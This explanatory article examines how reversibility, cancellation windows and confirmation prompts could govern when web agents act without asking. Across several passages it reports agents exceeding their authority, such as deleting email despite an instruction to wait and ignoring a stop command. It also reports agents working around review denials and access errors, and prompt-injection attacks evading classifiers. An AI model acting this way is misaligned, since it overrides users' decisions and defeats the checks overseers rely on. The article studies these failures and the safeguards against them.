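# Reversible and cancellable web actions as a basis for delegating tasks to AI agents

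## What makes a web action reversible or cancellable?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a user, either by clicking and typing or by calling functions that the site offers. People use web agents to shop, book travel, cancel orders and leave mailing lists. Browser makers have begun to build for them. WebMCP, a draft browser interface, lets a web page offer functions to agents, and Chrome for Developers (2026) gives multi-city travel booking and customer support forms as uses for it.

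Most clicks in such a task change nothing that matters, but a few spend money, end a contract or send a message. For these, the agent can either show a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve that particular action, or act without asking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that an agent becomes more useful in practice as the user stops checking each step, and that constant requests for approval can wear people down until their consent is superficial. But a user who learns of a wrong payment only after the agent has made it can no longer refuse it.

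One proposal is that an agent should act without asking when the user can undo or cancel the action within a known time, then report what it did, and ask first otherwise. The agent must therefore know in advance which actions the site lets users reverse, until when and on what terms. The proposal would have websites publish that information in machine-readable form. No website standard yet declares a cancellation window for agents, and writing one is hard because "undo" can refer to several different mechanisms.

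### From the undo command to the web

Undo began in programs that kept everything they changed in one place. By the early 1970s, some research systems had a command that restored a document to its state before the last edit. Nobody else had seen or changed the document, so restoring it removed every effect of the edit.

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart in 2007, the designer Aza Raskin argued that, as a general rule, software should carry out a command without a warning and let the user undo it. Raskin reasoned that people who have clicked "OK" on many warnings click it again out of habit, before they have thought about the question. A louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster, and a warning that forces them to type something draws their attention to the typing and away from the work they are about to lose. Gmail instead moved a deleted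 message to the trash and displayed an "Undo" link.

Much the same argument supports letting agents act without asking where undo exists, but applying it to other people's websites is a big step. A reader's comment under Raskin's article asked what undo should do in a shared text editor, and who should be allowed to use it, if one person deletes a passage and another types something in its place. Agents face the same difficulty because nearly everything they do on the web involves data that someone else also holds or uses.

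### Four things that "undo" can mean

Shi and DiFranzo describe recovery as whatever "stops, reverses, compensates for, or repairs the action". These are four different mechanisms, and a button marked "cancel" may trigger any of them.

An action that has not yet taken effect can be cancelled by simply stopping it. After a Gmail user clicks Send, an "Undo" link stays on the screen for a cancellation period that the user can set to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. A message stopped in that time never reaches anyone, so there is nothing to reverse. After that, the sender has no other way to recall the email, as the University of Michigan warns its staff and students in *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Gmail's cancellation period is a clear example of a cancellation window, which is the period in which someone can still stop an action or take it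 back on stated terms. The 14 or 30 days that a shop allows for returns are also a cancellation window, with different terms.

Restoring is what most people have in mind when they hear the word undo. Google Drive keeps a deleted file in the trash for 30 days, and an owner who restores it in that time has the same file again. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a paper that sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far anyone can recover from them, set three requirements for exact restoration:

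1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The person or agent that acted already has the authority to write that state back, with no one else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first requirement and fail the others, since it may show a customer's old delivery address without giving the customer a way to restore it. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with authority they already have. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the small, clear examples of ticking a box on an unsubmitted form and clearing a draft text field.

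Very often the earlier state can't be restored exactly, but a further action can make up for the effect. This is called compensation. For example, when a hotel refunds a booking less a fee, the guest ends up without the room and slightly poorer than before.

The concept comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with database operations that run for hours or days. A database normally makes an operation all-or-nothing by locking the records it touches until it finishes, so a long operation blocks other operations that need those records. The paper proposes breaking the long operation into a "saga", a sequence of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The programmer pairs each transaction, except the last, with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system then guarantees that either the whole sequence T₁, …, Tₙ runs,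 or it stops after some step j and the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, giving T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's running example, an airline reservation, shows why compensation differs from restoration. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a customer's transaction makes it 41, and six other people then book. To cancel the first customer's seat, the system cannot write 40 back into the database, because that would erase the six later bookings. It has to subtract one from the current figure of 47, which gives 46. The customer's booking is gone, but the database is in a state it had never been in before. Garcia-Molina and Salem say that such a step undoes the action "from a semantic point of view".

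A letter sent in error can be compensated for by a second letter explaining the problem, and a cheque by a stop-payment message to the bank, but a missile may have no compensation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) treats compensation as a range, from traditional undo to remedies built for a single application. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for programmers, warns that compensation logic does not generalise easily because it depends on information each application holds about its own steps. An agent that can see only a hotel's website is therefore unlikely to work out how the hotel would remedy a mistaken booking, so the hotel has to supply both the compensating operation and its terms.

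Repair through another person is the weakest of the four. Someone who finds a file they don't own in the Drive bin can make a copy, but otherwise must ask the owner to restore it, according to Google. Calling an airline's support desk about a wrongly cancelled ticket may well succeed, but it depends on opening hours and the discretion of whoever answers, and no one has promised a remedy. Garcia-Molina and Salem also relied on people. If a bug makes the compensating transaction itself fail, the system can neither finish the saga nor back out of it, and one way forward is for a programmer to fix the fault, which they called inelegant but practical. A remedy that depends on a stranger's goodwill gives an agent little assurance when it is deciding whether to act unasked, and it fails the second of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements.

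The four mechanisms do not cover every effect. An action is irreversible if it has an effect that nobody can undo or compensate for, and the clearest case is disclosing private information. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can still delete the stored message. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that write their own tools, has a separate category, "agent-reversible", for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the result. The distinction is useful because an agent's log can look clean after a rollback even though an email the agent sent is still in someone's inbox.

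### Unsubscribing and ordering, in both directions

If an agent unsubscribes its user from a free newsletter by mistake, it can subscribe again with the same address. The user is then in the same position as before, apart from an issue or two missed in between.

Cancelling a paid plan is harder to undo. Many plans stay active until the end of the paid period, and until then the seller may let the user withdraw the cancellation so that it never takes effect. After that, subscribing again restores the service but perhaps not the old price. If a user signed up years ago at 8 dollars a month and new customers pay 12, a mistaken cancellation costs her 48 dollars a year for as long as she stays. A check that compared only her subscription status before and after would miss this, because both would read "subscribed".

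If an agent signs up for a paid subscription by mistake, cancelling stops future charges, but the first payment comes back only if the seller refunds it. The seller also keeps the email address the agent entered, at least for a while, and may have already shared it.

An order for a pair of shoes can go through most of the mechanisms in a few weeks. Until the shop dispatches the parcel, the user can often stop the order by asking the shop to cancel it. After that, the remedy is compensation, in which the user returns the shoes for a refund that may not include postage. When the return period is over, the user can still write to customer service, but with no guarantee of a remedy. The agent pressed the same "Buy" button in every case, so the available remedy depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

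Cancelling the order can be riskier than placing it. The only way to undo a cancellation may be to order again, which works only if the shop still has that size at that price. If another customer has bought the last pair, the cancellation is final. The same is true of Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline seats. A cancelled seat returns to a common stock, where anyone can book it, and the person who gave it up has no special claim. So even if action B undoes action A, A may not undo B. An agent needs to check separately whether an order and its cancellation can be undone. If it treats every "cancel" button as harmless, it will eventually give up something it cannot get back, such as a concert ticket.

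### Who is acting, when, at what cost, and who has seen it

These examples suggest that reversibility depends partly on how the service works and partly on the circumstances, rather than being fixed by a verb such as "delete" or "buy". The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes a layer of software between agents and the services they use, which would turn an outgoing email into a draft and a deletion into a move to the trash. The agent's intention would be the same with or without the layer, but the layer would make its mistakes easier to undo. Miclchen lists the relevant circumstances as time, exposure, knock-on effects and cost, but the list should also include the identity of whoever is acting.

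Authority to undo an action comes first because without it the other questions do not arise. The owner of a deleted file can restore it from the bin with a click, but a colleague has to ask the owner to do it. An agent usually works through its user's login and so has the user's permissions, but its actions can also affect other people. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels travel for another passenger. The account holder may be able to rebook, but the passenger, who never chose to use the agent, may have no way to do anything.

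Some windows for reversing or cancelling an action last a fixed time, such as Gmail's 30 seconds or Drive's 30 days. After an owner permanently deletes a Drive file, Google may be able to recover it, but only within 25 days. Other windows last until a particular event. An order that can be cancelled "until dispatch" might remain cancellable for two days or twenty minutes, depending on the warehouse, and an agent cannot determine the deadline unless the shop supplies one. Delay also lets other people build on the mistaken state, so restoring the old version can erase their later work, as it did in some of Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments.

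Undoing an action can itself do harm. miclchen's example is a job offer, which is technically reversible because the employer can withdraw it, but doing so causes enormous damage to trust. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further step leads to an outcome the user accepts, at a bounded cost that the user can know beforehand. They add that a refund option alone does not show this. A fare marked "refundable" with no mention of the fee would not meet this standard.

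Once someone has seen information, no design can reverse that exposure. A sender can delete a workplace chat message in seconds, but anyone online may have read it already. An organiser can cancel a calendar invitation, but only after the guests have seen its title. Google notes that when an owner puts a Drive file in the trash, others can still open it until it is deleted forever. This helps colleagues when the owner trashed the file by mistake, but it also means that trashing a file shared with the wrong people does not stop them from opening it.

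By convention, Waghmare and Sufi class an action as irreversible if its purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. If a notification merely accompanies some other change, they class the action by whether that change is recoverable. Moving a restaurant booking by an hour is therefore reversible, even though the restaurant receives an email about it. They admit that a reviewer who counted every notification as exposure could reasonably assign a stricter class. Such a strict reading would make almost nothing on the web reversible, because so many actions send a notification. The convention seems sensible for everyday errands, but it will sometimes be wrong, for instance when an employer receives a notification that someone has booked a day at a clinic.

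### Reversible is not the same as unimportant

A consequential action is one important enough to call for the user's approval, whether or not it can be undone. People can easily confuse consequential with irreversible because many of the standard examples are both. The strictest tier in miclchen's scheme covers actions that are "genuinely irreversible or high-stakes", and it includes purchases without distinguishing refundable from final ones. According to specification.website's *WebMCP*, WebMCP's "consequential" label likewise covers significant, real-world and non-reversible actions together.

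Whether an action is reversible doesn't determine whether users want to be asked before the agent takes it. A thank-you note to a shop can't be recalled half a minute after the agent sends it, but hardly anyone would want a prompt for it. Most people would want to be told before the agent buys a 2,000-dollar plane ticket, even if it is fully refundable. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would interrupt the user for the note and buy the ticket without asking.

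Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility should not replace judgments of severity, limits on the agent's authority, or rules specific to fields such as medicine or finance. Their reason is that harm can occur before compensation arrives, and can affect people whom the compensation never reaches. If the 2,000 dollars comes back in ten days but the rent is due in three, the refund comes too late to pay it.

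## When do today's web agents ask first, and how well does asking work?

Developers of web agents already have to decide which actions need a confirmation prompt, and most of their rules group actions that are hard to undo with actions that are simply important. OpenAI at first rated the two separately. For Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025, it considered how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse the result, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. When Operator moved to a newer model later that year, OpenAI stated a broader aim that the agent should ask before finalising anything that affects "the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. That test covers purchases whether or not they can be reversed, so it includes both a refundable hotel room and a final-sale concert ticket.

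OpenAI has since withdrawn Operator and the product that absorbed it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* refers users to a newer cloud browser.

### The rules in late 2026

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers and can keep working after the user closes their laptop, so the user may be involved only when it prompts them. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks before an action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. It should therefore ask before paying for a flight, even if the fare is fully refundable, and before permanently deleting a file, even though that creates no commitment.

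For site tools, which are functions that a web page offers to ChatGPT through WebMCP, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sensitive activities instead of giving a general test. It also says that site tools follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks, so the list and the test presumably describe one policy, but they don't always agree. The list includes "deleting data", even when the site keeps a copy in the trash for a month, but omits cancelling a subscription, even though the user may never get the old price back.

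Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent. In manual mode, the user approves each action. In automatic mode, the default in the newer version of the side panel, Claude checks its own actions for safety and pauses only when it needs to. In the third mode, Claude neither pauses nor checks. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission for some actions and may not take certain others even if the user allows them. The guide does not explain how Claude can get that permission in a mode that never pauses.

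According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build for their own staff must by default get a person's approval before any action that can write data.

| Agent | Asks before | Refuses, or leaves to the user | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud browser | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Signing in, and the final step on some sites | Reversibility or importance |
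| OpenAI's site tools | Sharing personal information, buying, deleting, changing account permissions, sending messages | Entering passwords | A list of categories |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Any action that writes data, unless the agent's author changes the setting | No fixed list | Whether the action can change anything |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information | Buying, trading, creating accounts, permanent deletion, handling card or ID data | Two lists of categories |

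Only the cloud browser's rule explicitly mentions reversibility, as one of two grounds for asking. Anthropic's ban on permanent deletion comes close, because it depends on whether the user can get something back. Its ban on purchases applies regardless of reversibility, covering shoes with free returns as well as non-refundable fares. None of these rules refers to a cancellation window or the cost of cancelling. But an agent can apply a list of categories without knowing a shop's refund terms, which it usually doesn't know.

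Both companies also let users reduce the number of prompts. In the cloud browser, a user can approve a website once and not be asked about it again, though OpenAI treats approval of important actions separately. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card with a button marked "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and similar later ones that OpenAI considers low-risk.

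### Does the agent stop when it should?

A confirmation rule only helps if the agent recognises when to apply it. OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave, but a deployed agent receives the detailed confirmation policy as written instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how much those instructions help. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications for email, messaging, browsing and sales. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous requests and files that looked alike, but every task could be completed safely.

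The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as payments nobody had authorised, from 18.8% to 8.0%. It made much less difference for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to be more careful, whose rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. This is probably because a checkout page is easy to recognise, whereas an agent can disclose something private in the middle of an ordinary form or reply. If so, the policy is least reliable at preventing data leaks, which no one can undo.

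Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran a broader test of whether agents stay within what the user asked for, regardless of harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and Emily lost nothing she needed. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions.

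They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and wrote each one up as a contract with three parts:

1. The instruction that the user gave.
2. The criteria for having completed the task.
3. The specific actions that went beyond the instruction in the original case.

A run counts as out of authorisation if the agent takes any of the actions in the third part, even if it also completes the task. The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. The tasks cover travel, shopping and office work. Each task was run once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing in the test environment blocked the wrong action, and the agent could contact a simulated user at any time.

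Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

The researchers built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five everyday errands goes wrong. The figure could also be too low for these tasks, since an agent that overstepped in a way nobody had listed in advance would have passed. A language model judged the runs, and a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 97% of the authorisation judgments.

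Two of the comparisons bear on when agents should ask. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. So agents did not reliably hold back from the more harmful actions. In a second set of pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in the material (17.6%), so defending against such instructions would not prevent much of the overstepping.

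The agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest, and the association held after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, because an agent that is cautious enough to ask may also be cautious in other ways. Agents that asked still sometimes exceeded their authority even though the simulated user was more dependable than a real one, answering every question and refusing every proposal that went too far.

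People who use agents complain more about agents failing to ask than about agents asking needlessly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' accounts of agent failures into types, found 276 reports (4.2%) of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without permission, and 81 (1.2%) of agents asking when they should have proceeded. These counts probably overstate the difference in how often the two problems occur, because people are more likely to remember and report an agent that sent the wrong email than a prompt that wasted a few seconds.

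An agent can also lose an instruction to wait. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an open-source agent, OpenClaw, on her email account. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog article. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait appears to have been lost while the software was condensing the inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting email. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to her computer.

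When Yue asked the agent about the rule, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour can be wrong, so this reply is weak evidence, and the blog's account of the cause remains a plausible guess. In either case, the safeguard was one sentence in a long text, and the agent could delete mail with or without it. A check in the surrounding software that holds back the delete command until the user clicks doesn't depend on the model's memory.

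Agents follow written rules less reliably on long jobs, even when nothing drops out of memory. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents, on chains of related tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority often changed without anyone saying so. It found moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. These were mild cases, such as carrying information from one task into another, and none was severe.

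### Does the user read the prompt?

Asking at the right moment only helps if the person reads the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, develop approval fatigue, the same inattention that Raskin saw with "OK" buttons. Anthropic can now measure it.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, which suggests that they may consider single commands less carefully. Plans come up less often and users have opinions about them, whereas a single command may mean little without its context. In the same data, 62% of users had at some point either switched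 the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who were told it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

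Approval fatigue would predict this decline, which is the most useful result in the study. The low overall rate deserves more caution because the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may look harder at a prompt that could wipe their own work. Shell commands are also harder to read than "Pay 240 dollars to this airline". On the other hand, the swapped command was clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so an ordinary shopper faced with a subtler mistake, such as the right hotel in the wrong month, might do no better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

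Real users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. It argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

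Programming suits supervision by interruption unusually well. A developer can test the agent's code before releasing it and go back to an earlier version if it fails. Someone who steps in after a web agent has paid for a flight can undo the purchase only if the airline's terms allow it. This kind of supervision therefore relies on reversible actions. When an action can't be reversed, watching the agent closely only helps the user discover a mistake sooner.

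### How often do agents do something irreversible?

If irreversible actions are rare, an agent could ask about each one without tiring the user. Anthropic's autonomy study offers the best available estimate of how rare they are. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

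At face value, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about one call in 125. But the figure counts calls, and users experience tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The chance that the task contains at least one irreversible call is then

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or one task in three. Real calls aren't independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share of tasks could be well above or below that. The calculation only shows that a tiny share of calls can still mean a prompt in many tasks.

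The estimate is also weak evidence about web errands. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit counts as another reversible action. An agent that books a restaurant makes fewer calls, and the last one, the booking, affects the restaurant. Claude had to judge each call in isolation and couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one, so a test payment would have looked much like a real one. Anthropic also did not check its labels against whether a website would later have let the user undo the action. A model can't tell whether a hotel gives refunds just from a call to the hotel's booking function.

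For a web agent, then, 0.8% is a reason to think that the proposal could save prompts, but not a forecast of how many.

### What a prompt can do that undo cannot

Prompts are still useful. Outside a study, each of the 143 testers who refused the dangerous command would have prevented real damage. Users also reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage with a question when they care about its subject. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule that told the model when to ask also cut unauthorised transactions by four-fifths.

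A prompt also obtains the user's consent. If an agent makes a payment without asking, the user never decided to make it, even if it is later refunded in full. Emily could have moved her promotions back from the trash if her email service kept them there, but the agent would still have taken an action she had reserved for herself. Zhang and colleagues add that in professional settings, other people may hold the user responsible for what the agent does. However, a user who clicks through prompts out of habit has barely consented, even though the approval is on record.

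The strongest reason for asking first is that some effects, such as the disclosure of sensitive information, can only be stopped beforehand. OpenAI's rule for site tools requires ChatGPT to tell the user what sensitive information it will share, where and why, immediately before sending it. ChatGPT must also get confirmation, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. OpenAI also states that instructions from a website or site tool cannot authorise a sensitive action. Otherwise, an attacker could use a malicious page to tell the agent that the user had already agreed.

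How well a prompt works depends partly on how many others the user sees. Rules based on categories produce many prompts, because the same category can include both actions the user wants and actions they don't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach. Thirteen of the 18 involved spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something or reading private data. An agent that asked about all 13 would interrupt the user at least six times for actions the day's goals required, and each of those interruptions would make the user more likely to approve the next request without checking it.

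Anthropic's browser guide still advises users of automatic mode to pay close attention, or switch back to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages in their name. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* tells users always to confirm before Claude handles a sensitive or high-risk task.

### Handing the question to a second model

For routine steps, OpenAI and Anthropic are replacing the human reviewer with an automated one. OpenAI argues that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. In Codex, its programming agent, a feature called Auto-review has a separate agent grade any request to act outside a restricted area of the computer. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted and what the action is likely to do. Claude Code's auto mode similarly uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed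 and blocked, to look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the 1,053-person study, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Both missed the other 110. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little in this study, although someone who saw only a few prompts might have been more alert than these testers.

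Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Attackers can also try to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, but it still missed 7% of the attacks. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, which included attacks through a browser, hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when it ran without restrictions and in 5.83% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts against the Claude models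 in auto mode succeeded. But these models had an average failure rate of only 0.09% without auto mode, so their resistance came mostly from the models themselves.

A block is also useful only if the agent accepts it. In one of OpenAI's tests, each run began just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by resubmitting nearly the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a similar test with warnings from the working environment, such as "access denied" errors, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but a user who has just refused a purchase would hardly want the agent to look for another way to make it.

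These reviewers already consider reversibility when deciding whether an agent can act without asking, but they have to work out for themselves whether an action is reversible. In programming, they can often look it up. For example, one command in git, the program most developers use to keep old versions of their code, discards every change since the last saved version. The command is harmless if there are no such changes, but it could erase a day's unsaved work. Anthropic now shows the classifier the current state of the files before it judges that command. For a hotel booking, a reviewer would need the hotel's cancellation deadline and fee.

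## How could reversibility decide what an agent may do unasked?

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, which could give an agent a fixed rule to follow. Each class has a criterion for recovery and a suggested policy. The web examples in the table do not come from their paper.

| Class | Recovery criterion | Suggested policy | Example on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Comparing hotel prices |
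| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify the user | Moving the user's own unshared file to the trash |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a result the user accepts, at a limited cost that the user can know beforehand | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Booking a room with free cancellation until Friday |
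| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords, availability or physical things | Ask every time | Cancelling a ticket that only the airline's staff can reinstate |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can take back or make up for | Never act unasked | Sending a passport scan to a stranger |

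A user can still authorise an R4 action explicitly. The class only rules out taking it on the agent's own initiative.

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. Booking a hotel room with free cancellation would be R2, for example, but it also gives the hotel the user's name, address and phone number. If sharing those details counted as a disclosure, no purchase could be R2. A practical version of the rule would probably need a list of details the user is content to give any shop, so that only unusual ones, such as a passport number, raised the class to R4.

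Waghmare and Sufi use a similar list for a different problem, data leaks. Once an agent has read data in a session, their software treats any later action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page can leak data because an agent can put what it has read into the address it requests.

An action that the software does not recognise is also classed as R4. This default is cautious, but an agent that applied it strictly on today's unlabelled websites would ask the user before nearly every step.

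An agent can sometimes lower an action's class by preparing for it. If the agent copies the text of the user's private notes page before editing it, it can restore the old text, so the edit counts as R1. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the agent acts. If the copying fails, the edit keeps its original class. A saved copy never lowers the class of a payment or a disclosure.

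For shopping and travel, most of the possible savings are in R2. The software that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated asks by default before any action in R2, R3 or R4, so it asks before booking a refundable room as well as a non-refundable one. Only the pre-approved budget would avoid that prompt, and the scheme includes no method for setting the size of that budget.

### Other ways to divide actions

Two other schemes from 2026 classify actions differently because they serve other purposes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, wanted agents to cope when users change their minds halfway through a task. They use four classes: idempotent (their term for actions that change nothing in the outside world), reversible, compensable and irreversible. *Task-State Governance* has only the last three. Its rollback screen uses them to show the user which steps it can restore, and it locks and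 marks the irreversible ones. Neither scheme has a separate class for recovery that depends on another person's help. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification the same way, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class both as R4 if the purpose was to deliver the content. A correction can help an agent repair a task, but the stricter class makes more sense when an agent is deciding whether to ask first, because the recipient may read the original message before the correction arrives.

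*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes alone. Someone who knows the domain lists which action undoes which, and how confident they are in each entry. For an exact inverse, the score equals that confidence. A compensating action scores lower because of costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. Some inverses count only while a stated condition holds, and a cancellation window could be one such condition. In the main test, the software refused any action that scored below 0.80.

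Unlike R2, a score can distinguish a 5% cancellation fee from a 40% one, but it leaves out the size of the purchase. A 5% fee is $2 on a $40 order and $200 on a $4,000 cruise.

### When is a prompt worth its cost?

Decision theory can factor the amount at stake into whether an agent acts or asks first. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then chose the option with the highest expected value to the user. This produced two probability thresholds. The program did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. An undo button lowers the threshold for acting because it makes a wrong action less harmful.

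Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models in *Value of Information*. Before asking a question, their agent estimates how much the answer would improve its choice, and it asks only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, across tasks that included choosing flights and shopping from vague requests. In these tests, though, nobody could cancel or reverse the agent's choice.

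A rule for web agents has to include that possibility. The one derived here is an illustration, and no browser or standard uses it. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *m*, the chance that a prompt catches the error
- *d*, the chance that the user notices the error in time to reverse it
- *r*, the cost of reversing the action
- *L*, the loss if nobody reverses it
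- *a*, the cost of a prompt to the user

Once the agent has taken a wrong action, the user either notices in time and pays *r*, or does not and loses *L*. The average cost of a wrong action is therefore

C = d × r + (1 − d) × L.

If the agent acts unasked, the expected cost is p × C. If it asks first, the user pays *a* for certain, and a share 1 − m of the errors still gets through, so the expected cost is a + p × (1 − m) × C. Acting unasked is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

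p × m × (d × r + (1 − d) × L) < a.

The left side is the average loss that a prompt would prevent. The agent should ask when that loss outweighs the burden of the prompt.

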